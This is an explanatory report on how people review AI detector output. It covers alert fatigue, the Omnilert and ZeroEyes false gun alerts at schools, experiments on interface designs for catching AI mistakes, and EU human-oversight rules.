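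The medical version has an advantage over a home version because a transcript records everything said in the consultation, so a model can draw up a fairly complete list from it. In a home, the photographs would show only what the resident chose to capture. A second model can't find a hazard in a hallway that nobody photographed, and it may miss the same objects as the first model if both learned from similar pictures. A fixed list avoids some of these problems but leaves out unusual hazards, which someone in the room would still have to notice.

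## What happens when false alarms are frequent or the decision is urgent?

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw a few dozen cases in one sitting. A detector in everyday use raises alarms for months or years, and people learn how often it is wrong. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many false or unimportant alarms. The "cry wolf" effect is the narrower tendency to respond late, or not at all, to a real hazard after many false alarms.

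In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, only some of which were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people also took longer to act on warnings that were less often true.

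Matching is usually worse than choosing one response and sticking to it. Suppose that a quarter of alarms are true, nobody can tell which, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who responds to a random quarter of alarms will be right 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), compared with 75% for someone who ignores them all.

The two mistakes are rarely equally bad, though. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is true, *L* the harm from ignoring a true one and *C* the cost of responding to a false one, a response is worthwhile when

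*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If ignoring a true alarm is nine times as bad as responding to a false one, people should respond whenever the chance that the alarm is true is above 10%. A resident who can check a rug warning with a glance should therefore look at every one, even if most are false.

### When overriding an alarm is reasonable

Prescribing software often warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and unsafe doses, and they can override a warning and continue. A review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

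Some overrides are correct, so those figures are less alarming than they look. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts and judged whether overrides were appropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |
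| All types | 53% | 53% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but nearly all of the allergy overrides were appropriate, whereas nearly all of the kidney overrides were mistakes. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether people have stopped paying attention. To reduce overrides, a hospital could safely drop many of the allergy alerts, but dropping the kidney alerts would remove warnings that doctors needed and were ignoring.

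Frequent false alarms don't always produce a cry-wolf effect either. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but it found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could watch the same traffic as the software, so they didn't have to guess which alerts were true.

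When false alarms are frequent, an organisation may turn the detector off before its staff lose patience with it. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School, which had agreed to help train a detector called Wi-AI, turned it off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. A detector that is off raises no false alarms, but it also can't find a real gun.

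### Baltimore County: the alert that outlived its cancellation

The trade-off is much harder in gun detection, because people can die if the system misses a gun, and a false alarm can send armed police to a child. Taki Allen, 16, had been eating Doritos after football practice when an AI system mistook what he was holding for a gun. Police handcuffed him outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on October 20, 2025.

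The system, Omnilert, searches the district's security camera footage for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert's monitoring staff check flagged images first, and if they forward an alert, the district's safety staff decide whether to call the police. The timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the company's role, which comes from its statement to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

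| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Judged that the image showed a gun and forwarded it |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department representative | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The school's principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
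| 7:23 | First officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The first reviewers accepted a false alarm. The second group correctly rejected it within two minutes, but police still arrived 17 minutes after the rejection.

The state's Inspector General for Education investigated and published findings in November 2025. The Banner reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

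In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Allen and three friends allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Omnilert could cancel the alert only in its own system, so anyone who received the screenshot would have had to check the system, or ask someone who had, to learn that the alert had been cancelled.

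A representative of the police department had helped to cancel the alert, and ten of the 15 people who received the notification worked for the department. But the officers who came were responding to a phone call and had not seen the cancellation, according to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). The lawsuit says that eight officers, several with guns drawn, forced the four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer cited the Omnilert system as the reason.

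The school district and Omnilert initially told The Banner that the technology had worked as intended. Omnilert's spokesperson said that the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it made it resemble a gun, and that it still looked like one to most people who knew it wasn't. Allen, whom police showed the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge how understandable the first reviewers' mistake was. The district's three reviewers, however, recognised the mistake in a minute or two.

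The district also changed its account of the principal's responsibility. A spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's officer, then clarified that administrators should work directly with the central security staff. The district later explained that it sends alerts to principals only "for awareness purposes". That rule works only if principals remember, while looking at a possible gunman outside their school, that the alert requires no action from them. The inspector general couldn't verify that the original training had taken place because nobody supplied attendance logs.

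### Florida: the reviewer who confirmed a clarinet

On December 9, 2025, another company's system, ZeroEyes, flagged a man in camouflage at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The alert was for a suspected weapon "held in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to the Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The school went into lockdown, and police arrived within minutes. An officer searched classrooms but couldn't find the man.

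Dispatchers then told the officer that a closer look at the image showed the weapon might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room and found a student with a clarinet, dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day. The student told police he did not realize that the way he had been holding the clarinet could cause an alert. Police took no further action.

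ZeroEyes says that trained employees review every alert before the company sends it, so one of them must have accepted the detector's mistake. But its co-founder Sam Alaimo told the *Post*, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He said the student appeared to be aiming at a door and strongly resembled someone about to shoot.

News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), based on the police report, says that the student was also wearing a tactical vest, which makes the reviewer's decision easier to understand. A parent who supported the system complained that the school's message to families left out the vest, so people mocked the detector. The superintendent told the parent that the system had worked as intended. The principal's message asked families to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

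Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has studied school security systems, blames the conditions of the review. He told the *Post* that if a computer reports a gun and seconds may matter, the reviewer will tend to say it is a weapon. Marlow sees this tendency as a flaw, but Alaimo thinks reviewers should lean that way because school officials and police want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt".

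By the formula above, Alaimo's position can be reasonable. If one alert in a hundred is real, sending police to all of them is worthwhile when ignoring a real alert is more than 99 times as bad as responding needlessly, and a school shooting might well be that much worse. But the harm of a needless response includes the risk that an officer shoots a child, and the formula compares only responding with doing nothing. Staff can also take a second look at the image, which took no more than two minutes in Baltimore County. In Florida, the officer didn't have to wait for a second look because someone kept checking the picture while he searched.

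A low threshold also makes a reviewer's confirmation weaker evidence. If reviewers confirm anything they can't rule out, "a trained person has verified this" may only mean that the object could be a gun, and the police need to know that. In Baltimore County, an uncertain image had become a report of a person with a weapon by the time officers arrived.

### How a correction reaches the police

A better reviewer at ZeroEyes might have prevented the Florida lockdown. The correction there came from the dispatchers, who were already in contact with the officer. At Kenwood, in Baltimore County, the second reviewers were already right, so improving their judgement would have changed nothing. They lacked a way to reach whoever acted next. The correction went out as a text message, while the false alarm went by screenshot and telephone.

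The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the investigators also raised a more basic problem, which is that the district loses control of the notifications once police are involved. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators in November 2025. The police department retrained too, and reminded its school officers about after-hours procedures.

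Sending alerts to fewer people would address the Kenwood failure most directly. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. But the principal may be best placed to recognise a student or lock a door, and would hear about a real gun later.

The plaintiffs' lawyers want changes further along the chain. In Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, they propose that:

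- software record each cancellation automatically in the police dispatch system;
- dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers;
- officers learn when a call began with an AI alert;
- designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

The second proposal depends on the third, because a dispatcher who hears only that there is a suspicious person with a weapon has no reason to look for a cancelled Omnilert alert. The fourth would have stopped the Kenwood response, but it could be dangerous if the reviewers had cancelled an alert about a real gun and a teacher could now see it. An exception for new evidence, which would include a teacher's sighting but not a screenshot of the old image, would cover that case.

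The students also ask the court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert until they have adequate procedures for verification, cancellation and training. They allege in the complaint that the system is still running at Kenwood, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. An Omnilert spokesperson said the company was "truly sorry" for the fear the students experienced. No court has yet tested the students' allegations.

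### What the published figures leave out

The best public figures on Omnilert come from the inspector general. Matthews reports that monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged. Of the alerts that then went to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both rates held, 10,000 initial flags would lead to 400 alerts to the district, fewer than four of which would require notifying the police.

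The second figure isn't a false-positive rate, although the lawsuit treats it as one above 99%. Some alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, and a detector that flags a realistic toy is working roughly as its makers intended. In Charles County, Stoddard said the district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting parents when Omnilert flagged children with toy weapons. He apparently didn't count those alerts as false.

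Even so, a 1% rate is hard to reconcile with the 90% probability of a gun that, according to the lawsuit, the software gave at Kenwood. If that score were accurate, about nine in ten alerts with the same score would show a gun. Either such high scores are rare among forwarded alerts, many of those alerts showed guns or replicas that didn't require police, or the score is much too high, and a principal can't tell which from the score alone.

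The principal may have taken the alert so seriously, despite the low rate, because a single principal might see so few alerts that each one still felt like an emergency. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, but these were spread across 165 schools. Three thousand alerts, for example, would average only 18 per school over two years. The central safety staff could see all 3,000, so they would be more at risk of alert fatigue but also far more practised at recognising false alarms.

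Omnilert's *The Promise and Limits of AI in Security* argues that human review can remedy the cry-wolf effect, because responders learn to hesitate after false alarms and act faster when a person has filtered the alerts first. This is plausible and fits the laboratory results on response times. But the article gives no false-alarm rate for Omnilert's product, before or after review, and no measured response times with and without review. It suggests that an analyst typically needs less than ten seconds to review a clip, but the Kenwood alert passed that kind of review.

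ZeroEyes told the *Post* that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. Calculating its precision would also require the number of false alerts over the same period. The total also doesn't show how many of those weapons posed a threat.

A useful public record would show the number of alerts at each stage, separated into real guns, replicas and harmless objects. It would also show how many alerts reviewers cancelled, how long each cancellation took to reach everyone who had received the alert, and how often police responded anyway. Comparing error rates between groups of students would help settle another dispute at Kenwood, about race. The inspector general found no bias, noting that the software doesn't take race into account, but Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. Software can make more mistakes about some groups than others even if it doesn't take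 race into account.

Missed guns are harder to count, because most leave no alert to examine. One miss became known in January 2025, when a student killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. The system did not detect the gun because the gunman was too far from the cameras, the *Post* reported, citing CNN. It sent no image for review, so no reviewer could have corrected the mistake.

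## Which interface designs help people review better?

Designers can change what reviewers see, when they see it and how much work it takes to disagree. To judge such a change, researchers need to measure both how often people accept the machine's correct output and how often they reject its wrong output. A design that only makes people agree more often raises the first rate and lowers the second. If the machine is usually right, people's overall accuracy still improves, even though they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

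### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

"Cognitive forcing" means arranging a task so that people have to think before accepting a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

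Some people worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. One forcing design made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and then let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

| Design | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI's wrong suggestion |
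|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, without reducing overall accuracy. But on meals the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people with no AI. The benefit went mainly to people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. For everyone else, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

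The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but they would take very different amounts of time in a home. An average RASSAR scan produced about 12 warnings, so a 30-second wait for each would add six minutes to a scan that takes less than two. A button takes one tap. Deciding first takes longer, but it is the only design in which the resident searches the room before seeing marks that could cut the search short. In Kunar's mammogram experiments, participants missed fewer cancers when they searched in that order.

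Radiologists already combine their own reading with AI results in several orders. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes a "second-reader" approach, in which the radiologist reads the images alone and then again with the AI's results. In the "first-reader" approach, the AI analyzes the images first and the radiologist examines the candidates it found, which is selective review.

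A resident who searched the whole home before seeing any warnings would be doing a manual inspection, which took about ten minutes in the RASSAR tests. Searching one room first, perhaps the bathroom or kitchen, would be a reasonable compromise.

### Confidence, doubt and wording

A confidence display shows the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. One group in the meal experiment saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was low, and did no better than the group that saw only the explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, also lists showing uncertainty as having no effect, but cites only one study for this. Words may work better than numbers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong answers that included a phrase such as "I'm not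 sure, but...", though the effect depended on the exact phrase.

A confidence score can also be badly wrong, as Omnilert's apparently was at Kenwood. It is safer to display how often the detector's warnings about that type of hazard have proved wrong in testing, such as "About half of this app's medicine warnings have been wrong". RASSAR's ten-home test would supply that number, but the experiments on confidence did not test this kind of display.

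An AI's answer can make reviewers less willing to admit their doubts. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy helped somewhat, but they still said it far less often than people without AI. Reviewers will therefore probably underuse an "unsure" button beside a confident warning.

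The wording of a warning matters too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only added a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

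A home app could likewise write "Bottle within a child's reach, possibly medicine" instead of "Lock this medicine away". But a description may also persuade fewer people when the warning is correct.

### Explanations and visible evidence

Explanations often make people believe an AI more without helping them judge whether they should. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI assessed the photographs and the specifications separately, then combined the assessments into one piece of advice. All participants saw the combined advice, and some also saw the separate assessments, a written explanation, or both.

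| What people saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People shown the fullest display had the best overall score but caught the smallest share of mistakes. Explanations led people to accept more correct advice but did not measurably change how much wrong advice they rejected. Separate assessments led people to accept more advice, both correct and wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups.

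Showing people the AI's separate assessments affected them only when the assessments agreed. Seeing that agreement reduced how often people rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. Yet the AI was no more likely to be right when its assessments agreed, because Mishra's team had chosen the cars that way, and both assessments came from the same underlying model. A hazard app that reports "two checks agree" could therefore mislead residents if one model did both checks.

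These results come from an AI that was mostly right, and a display that helps reviewers in that case can do harm when the detector is mostly wrong. The detector in the earlier worked example raised 67 flags, of which 18 were correct. If reviewers behaved like the people judging cars, those with the plainest display would keep an average of 12.2 real hazards and 27.5 false alarms. Those with the fullest display would keep more of both, 13.9 and 31.7, and would judge 47% of the flags correctly, compared with 50% for the plainest display.

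Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with a similar result. AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's prediction did not improve it further. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

Some explanations do help people catch mistakes, though. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest route through a network and 210 others to correct spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. The team expected partial explanations to make people think harder. People did accept fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but they accepted even fewer with a full one. *Explanations Can Reduce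 Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues from five studies with 731 people that the effort of using an explanation matters, and that people benefit when the explanation is easy to understand.

These results probably differ because only some of the explanations let people check the answer. Someone who sees each step of a route can add up the distances. Mishra's explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but provided no new evidence about the car, which the team suggests is one reason the explanations didn't expose mistakes.

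For a home hazard, the most useful explanation may be a better picture. If the app mistakes a bottle of soy sauce for medicine, an enlarged photograph lets the resident read the label. For a counter, the app could draw a line between the two points it measured and show the height and the limit beside it, so that the resident can see whether the line starts at the floor. A sentence such as "Small bottles on counters are often medicine" would give the resident a reason to agree without helping them check whether the app is right.

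### Prompts that make people pause

A well-timed warning can work without demanding much effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people made choices, such as which hotel to book, while a chatbot tried to steer them with flattery and other manipulative tactics. Without help, they followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. A warning during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other two. The study was small, so it doesn't prove that writing a reply weakened the warning, but it gives no reason to require one.

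Eighty percent of the participants never reported a manipulative message, including many who had received warnings. People may change what they do without reporting a problem, so a developer who judges a warning by counting reports will underestimate how well it works.

Questions that make people reflect have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted mistake. Before giving their verdict, some people identified the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

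People asked to consider assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those asked to consider changes, but neither group differed significantly from people asked no questions. The paper recommends the assumptions question, but that group's accuracy went from highest in the raw results to lowest after the team adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Participants rated the question about changes as more helpful, although the people asked it accepted faulty drafts most often, so residents' preferences may be a poor basis for choosing a prompt.

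*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the effect of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies. A pause may help more if the system uses it only when people are likely to trust the AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that forcing people to consider the advice closely when their trust was high improved their decisions. Showing a ten-second "AI is thinking" message when their trust was low did not make them less likely to dismiss good advice.

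A home app has no measure of how much a resident trusts it, but it could interrupt only when a mistake would be serious, such as before someone removes a warning about a missing smoke alarm. LabelAId's dialog was also selective, appearing only when the software detected a likely mistake.

### Making corrections easy to enter

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) gives general principles for this part of the screen. It advises designers to make AI output easy to dismiss when people don't want it and easy to correct when it is wrong. It also recommends inviting feedback on specific parts of the output and telling people how their actions will affect the system.

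Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues tested the guidelines in 2023 by surveying people about products that either followed or broke them. Such surveys measure what people think of a product, so they can't show whether people catch more of its mistakes. Other experiments have tested easy correction and granular feedback more directly. For example, the typing requirement in Beck's experiment made people flag fewer values, both correct and incorrect. None of the experiments above isolated the effect of easy dismissal or of telling people what their correction will do.

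Inconvenience can also keep people from using a tool. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists used the AI's viewer to read the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Scans not tagged as normal were more likely to need discussion with colleagues, and the two programs didn't display each other's annotations properly. The radiologists therefore weren't using the AI's viewer for the scans where its marks were most likely to matter.

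Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison of ways to enter a correction, in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*. Participants had 30 minutes to check up to 100 short videos, each with a description that might be wrong. One group answered yes or no, one marked the wrong words, one replaced them and one could rewrite the whole description. The team analysed results from 136 people, after excluding 13 who scored below 60%.

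Yes-or-no answers were fastest, marking words took longer, and replacing words and rewriting, which both required typing, took longest. Rewriting scored highest for quality over the whole session, but by the last quarter it had become faster than replacing words, and its quality had fallen below that of both marking and replacing. The quality scores aren't fully comparable, because a yes-or-no answer could earn only 0 or 1, while people who typed could earn partial credit and extra credit for adding details. The team measured effort by response time and did not ask participants how demanding the work felt.

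Shahriari's team then trained two video models on the feedback and tested whether they could recognise wrong descriptions.

| Feedback used in training | Accuracy, LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy, Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Description rewritten | 90% | 75% |

Richer feedback generally produced better models, but the test used only ten video clips. The models also received the reviewer's feedback along with each description, apparently during the test as well as in training. A model given "the user answered no" can reach the right verdict without using the video, so these scores may overstate how well the models learned to recognise mistakes.

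The team also had a language model turn the short answers into full sentences. For Video-LLaVA, this raised accuracy from 68% to 82% when people had supplied replacement words, but lowered it from 65% to 26% when they had only answered yes or no, because the language model then had to invent what was wrong. If a resident deletes a warning without giving a reason, a developer should leave the reason blank.

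Fatigue is probably a minor concern for a resident reviewing a dozen warnings, but volunteers who check hundreds of street photographs would do better with structured choices and an optional text box.

Letting people correct a detector may also change their opinion of it. Shahriari and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan in which people adjusted the boxes that a simulated system drew around objects. Giving feedback could lower people's trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, even when it was improving. Residents might respond by checking more carefully or by no longer using the app.

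### Planted test cases

Researchers plant mistakes to measure how reviewers respond, and an app could do the same in everyday use. It could add a false warning to a scan, wait for the resident's response and then reveal that the warning was a test. It could also hold back a correct warning until the resident has finished adding missed hazards, to see whether they find that hazard unaided.

Ghosh's and Shahriari's teams used known mistakes to score people, but did not test whether people become more careful when they learn their scores. The LabelAId trial suggests that feedback can work quickly when people share a simple misunderstanding, as they did about driveways. Residents might benefit in the same way, but this is a guess.

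Planted cases are better established as a measurement, but one home can't provide enough of them. Adding two false warnings to a scan with 12 real ones gives the resident 17% more to check. If a resident rejects seven of ten planted warnings over several scans, their true rejection rate could be from 35% to 93%. Forty planted warnings across 20 homes, with the same 70% rejected, would narrow the range to 53–83%, enough to detect a large difference between two screens.

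The app would have to remove all planted warnings from the report and keep them out of the training data. It should never hold back a warning about a serious hazard, because a resident might close the app before the warning appears.

### A review screen for one flag

Suppose the app has flagged the soy sauce bottle on the kitchen counter as medicine within a child's reach. Before showing any warnings for the kitchen, it asks the resident to mark anything there that looks dangerous. Then it shows the flag with the fields below.

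| Element | What the resident sees | Why include it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An enlarged photograph, with "Possibly medicine. About half of these warnings have been wrong." | The resident can read the label | Experiments on other tasks for evidence people can check; judgement for the error rate |
| Present or absent | "Is this medicine?" Yes / No | It separates a false alarm from an unwanted warning | Judgement |
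| Unsure | "Can't tell", the same size as "Yes" and "No" | AI advice discourages people from admitting doubt | Experiments show the problem; the button is judgement |
| Problem for whom | "Who could this harm?" Me / Someone else here / A visitor / Nobody | One person's preference shouldn't hide a danger to another | Studies show that needs differ; the field is judgement |
| Location | "Kitchen counter, left of the sink", with a marker to drag | Other people can find the object, and the model can learn from it | Judgement |
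| Severity | Minor / Serious / Life-threatening | The app can ask for a second check on serious hazards | Judgement |
| Reason | "Food or drink", "Locked away", "I accept the risk" or optional text | Detail can improve training, but compulsory typing may discourage corrections | Experiments on other tasks |
| Add a missed hazard | A button that stays on screen, with a short checklist for the room | Checking flags can't raise recall | Arithmetic for the need; judgement for the design |
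| Undo | "Undo", and a list of removed warnings | People press the wrong button or change their minds | Judgement |
| Notice | "This removes the warning from this report. Future scans may show it again." | Residents may expect the app to learn | Interviews suggest the need; the wording is judgement |

In this example, the resident can reject the warning as easily as accept it, with one tap. Tapping "No" removes the warning and closes the remaining fields, though the resident can still give "Food or drink" as a reason. After tapping "Yes", the resident can say whom the bottle might harm and how seriously. If the flag concerned a missing smoke alarm, the app would ask for a photograph of the alarm before removing the warning.

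Reviewers take longer to answer separate questions than to press a single delete button, but the questions may produce better answers. Shahriari and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Dey, Rosenthal and Veloso in which people responded better to specific, detailed questions than to general ones.

The app should follow up when a resident answers "Can't tell", or residents will learn to avoid that answer. It could first ask for a closer photograph, then offer to send it to a relative or therapist. Until someone decides whether the hazard is real, the warning should stay in the report, marked as unchecked.

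A button for adding a hazard has a precedent in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where second readers could add marks as well as confirm or dismiss them. The study did not test review without this option. A checklist such as "Counter height, smoke alarm, loose rugs, cables" would help residents who don't know what counts as a hazard. It could also lead them to overlook hazards it leaves out, so it should end with "Anything else?"

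When a resident undoes a change, the app has to update everyone who received the earlier version. If the resident has already sent the report to a therapist, restoring a warning on the phone should also restore it in the therapist's copy. The cancelled alert at Kenwood shows what can happen when an update doesn't reach everyone. The notice must accurately describe what the system does. An app that stores preferences would display "Future scans will hide this for you", and one that collects training data would ask for separate permission to use the photograph.

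Nobody has tested this combination. A developer could do so by giving half of a group of residents this screen and the other half a plain delete button, with the same planted false alarms and held-back warnings for both. The comparison should count the minutes each group spent, the correct warnings they removed and the hazards they missed, because a screen can help residents remove false alarms while making all three worse.

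## What do the rules require of human review and of detectors that keep learning?

Most of the detectors described so far fall outside the main rules for high-risk and medical AI. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but that duty begins in December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a series of updates to a medical detector in advance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against companies that make false or unsupported claims about what they sell.

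| Detector | EU human oversight rule | FDA update plan | FTC action over false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-scanning app such as RASSAR | Probably not | Probably not | If a company sells it |
| Project Sidewalk's image models | Probably not | No | If a company sells them |
| Software that marks suspected cancers on mammograms | From August 2028, if it needs an outside safety assessment | Yes | Yes |
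| Gun detector in a school | Probably not, unless it also identifies people | No | Yes |
| Automated tool for website accessibility | Probably not | No | Yes |

The entries marked "probably" are interpretations of the rules' wording, not official rulings.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight. The company that makes a high-risk system must supply it in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

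- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Being aware of automation bias is a weak defence against it. The airport screeners studied by Huegli and colleagues missed more knives despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on makers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the work setting, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. An inspector can more easily check whether staff attended a training session than whether they were still aware of the bias six months later. Article 14 sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch, though planted test cases could measure that share.

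Overseers also can't use their power to override output when the detector misses a hazard, because there is no output to override. The duty to help overseers understand the system's limits may be more useful for misses. A maker could partly meet this duty by reporting the detector's recall and the hazards it tends to miss.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. The rule would not cover the alert at Kenwood High School, because Omnilert's software detects guns rather than identifying people, and the school is in Maryland, outside the EU. A similar rule for gun detection would have stopped the response there, because the district's reviewers rejected the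 alert that Omnilert's staff had accepted.

Requiring two confirmations also means missing more real hazards. In the earlier worked example, one reviewer left 9.8 false alarms and 16.2 of the 20 real hazards on the list. If two such reviewers judged independently and both had to agree, only about two false alarms would remain, but the number of real hazards on the list would fall to 14.6. Requiring two confirmations may suit face recognition, where a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, better than a search for fire risks.

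### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Medical devices can qualify this way. The second is to have a listed use in one of eight sensitive areas, including biometrics and critical infrastructure. Draft guidance from the European Commission puts fire alarm control in cloud computing centres in the second group.

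A home-scanning app has a safety purpose only in the everyday sense, which isn't enough. Unlike software that controls a gas shutdown system, it isn't part of a regulated product, and checking a private home for rugs doesn't appear to be a listed use.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed what the rules cover and when they apply. Article 14, the oversight rule, will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, so as of December 2026 no company has to comply with it. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that makers were supposed to follow. They have since published one standard, on quality management.

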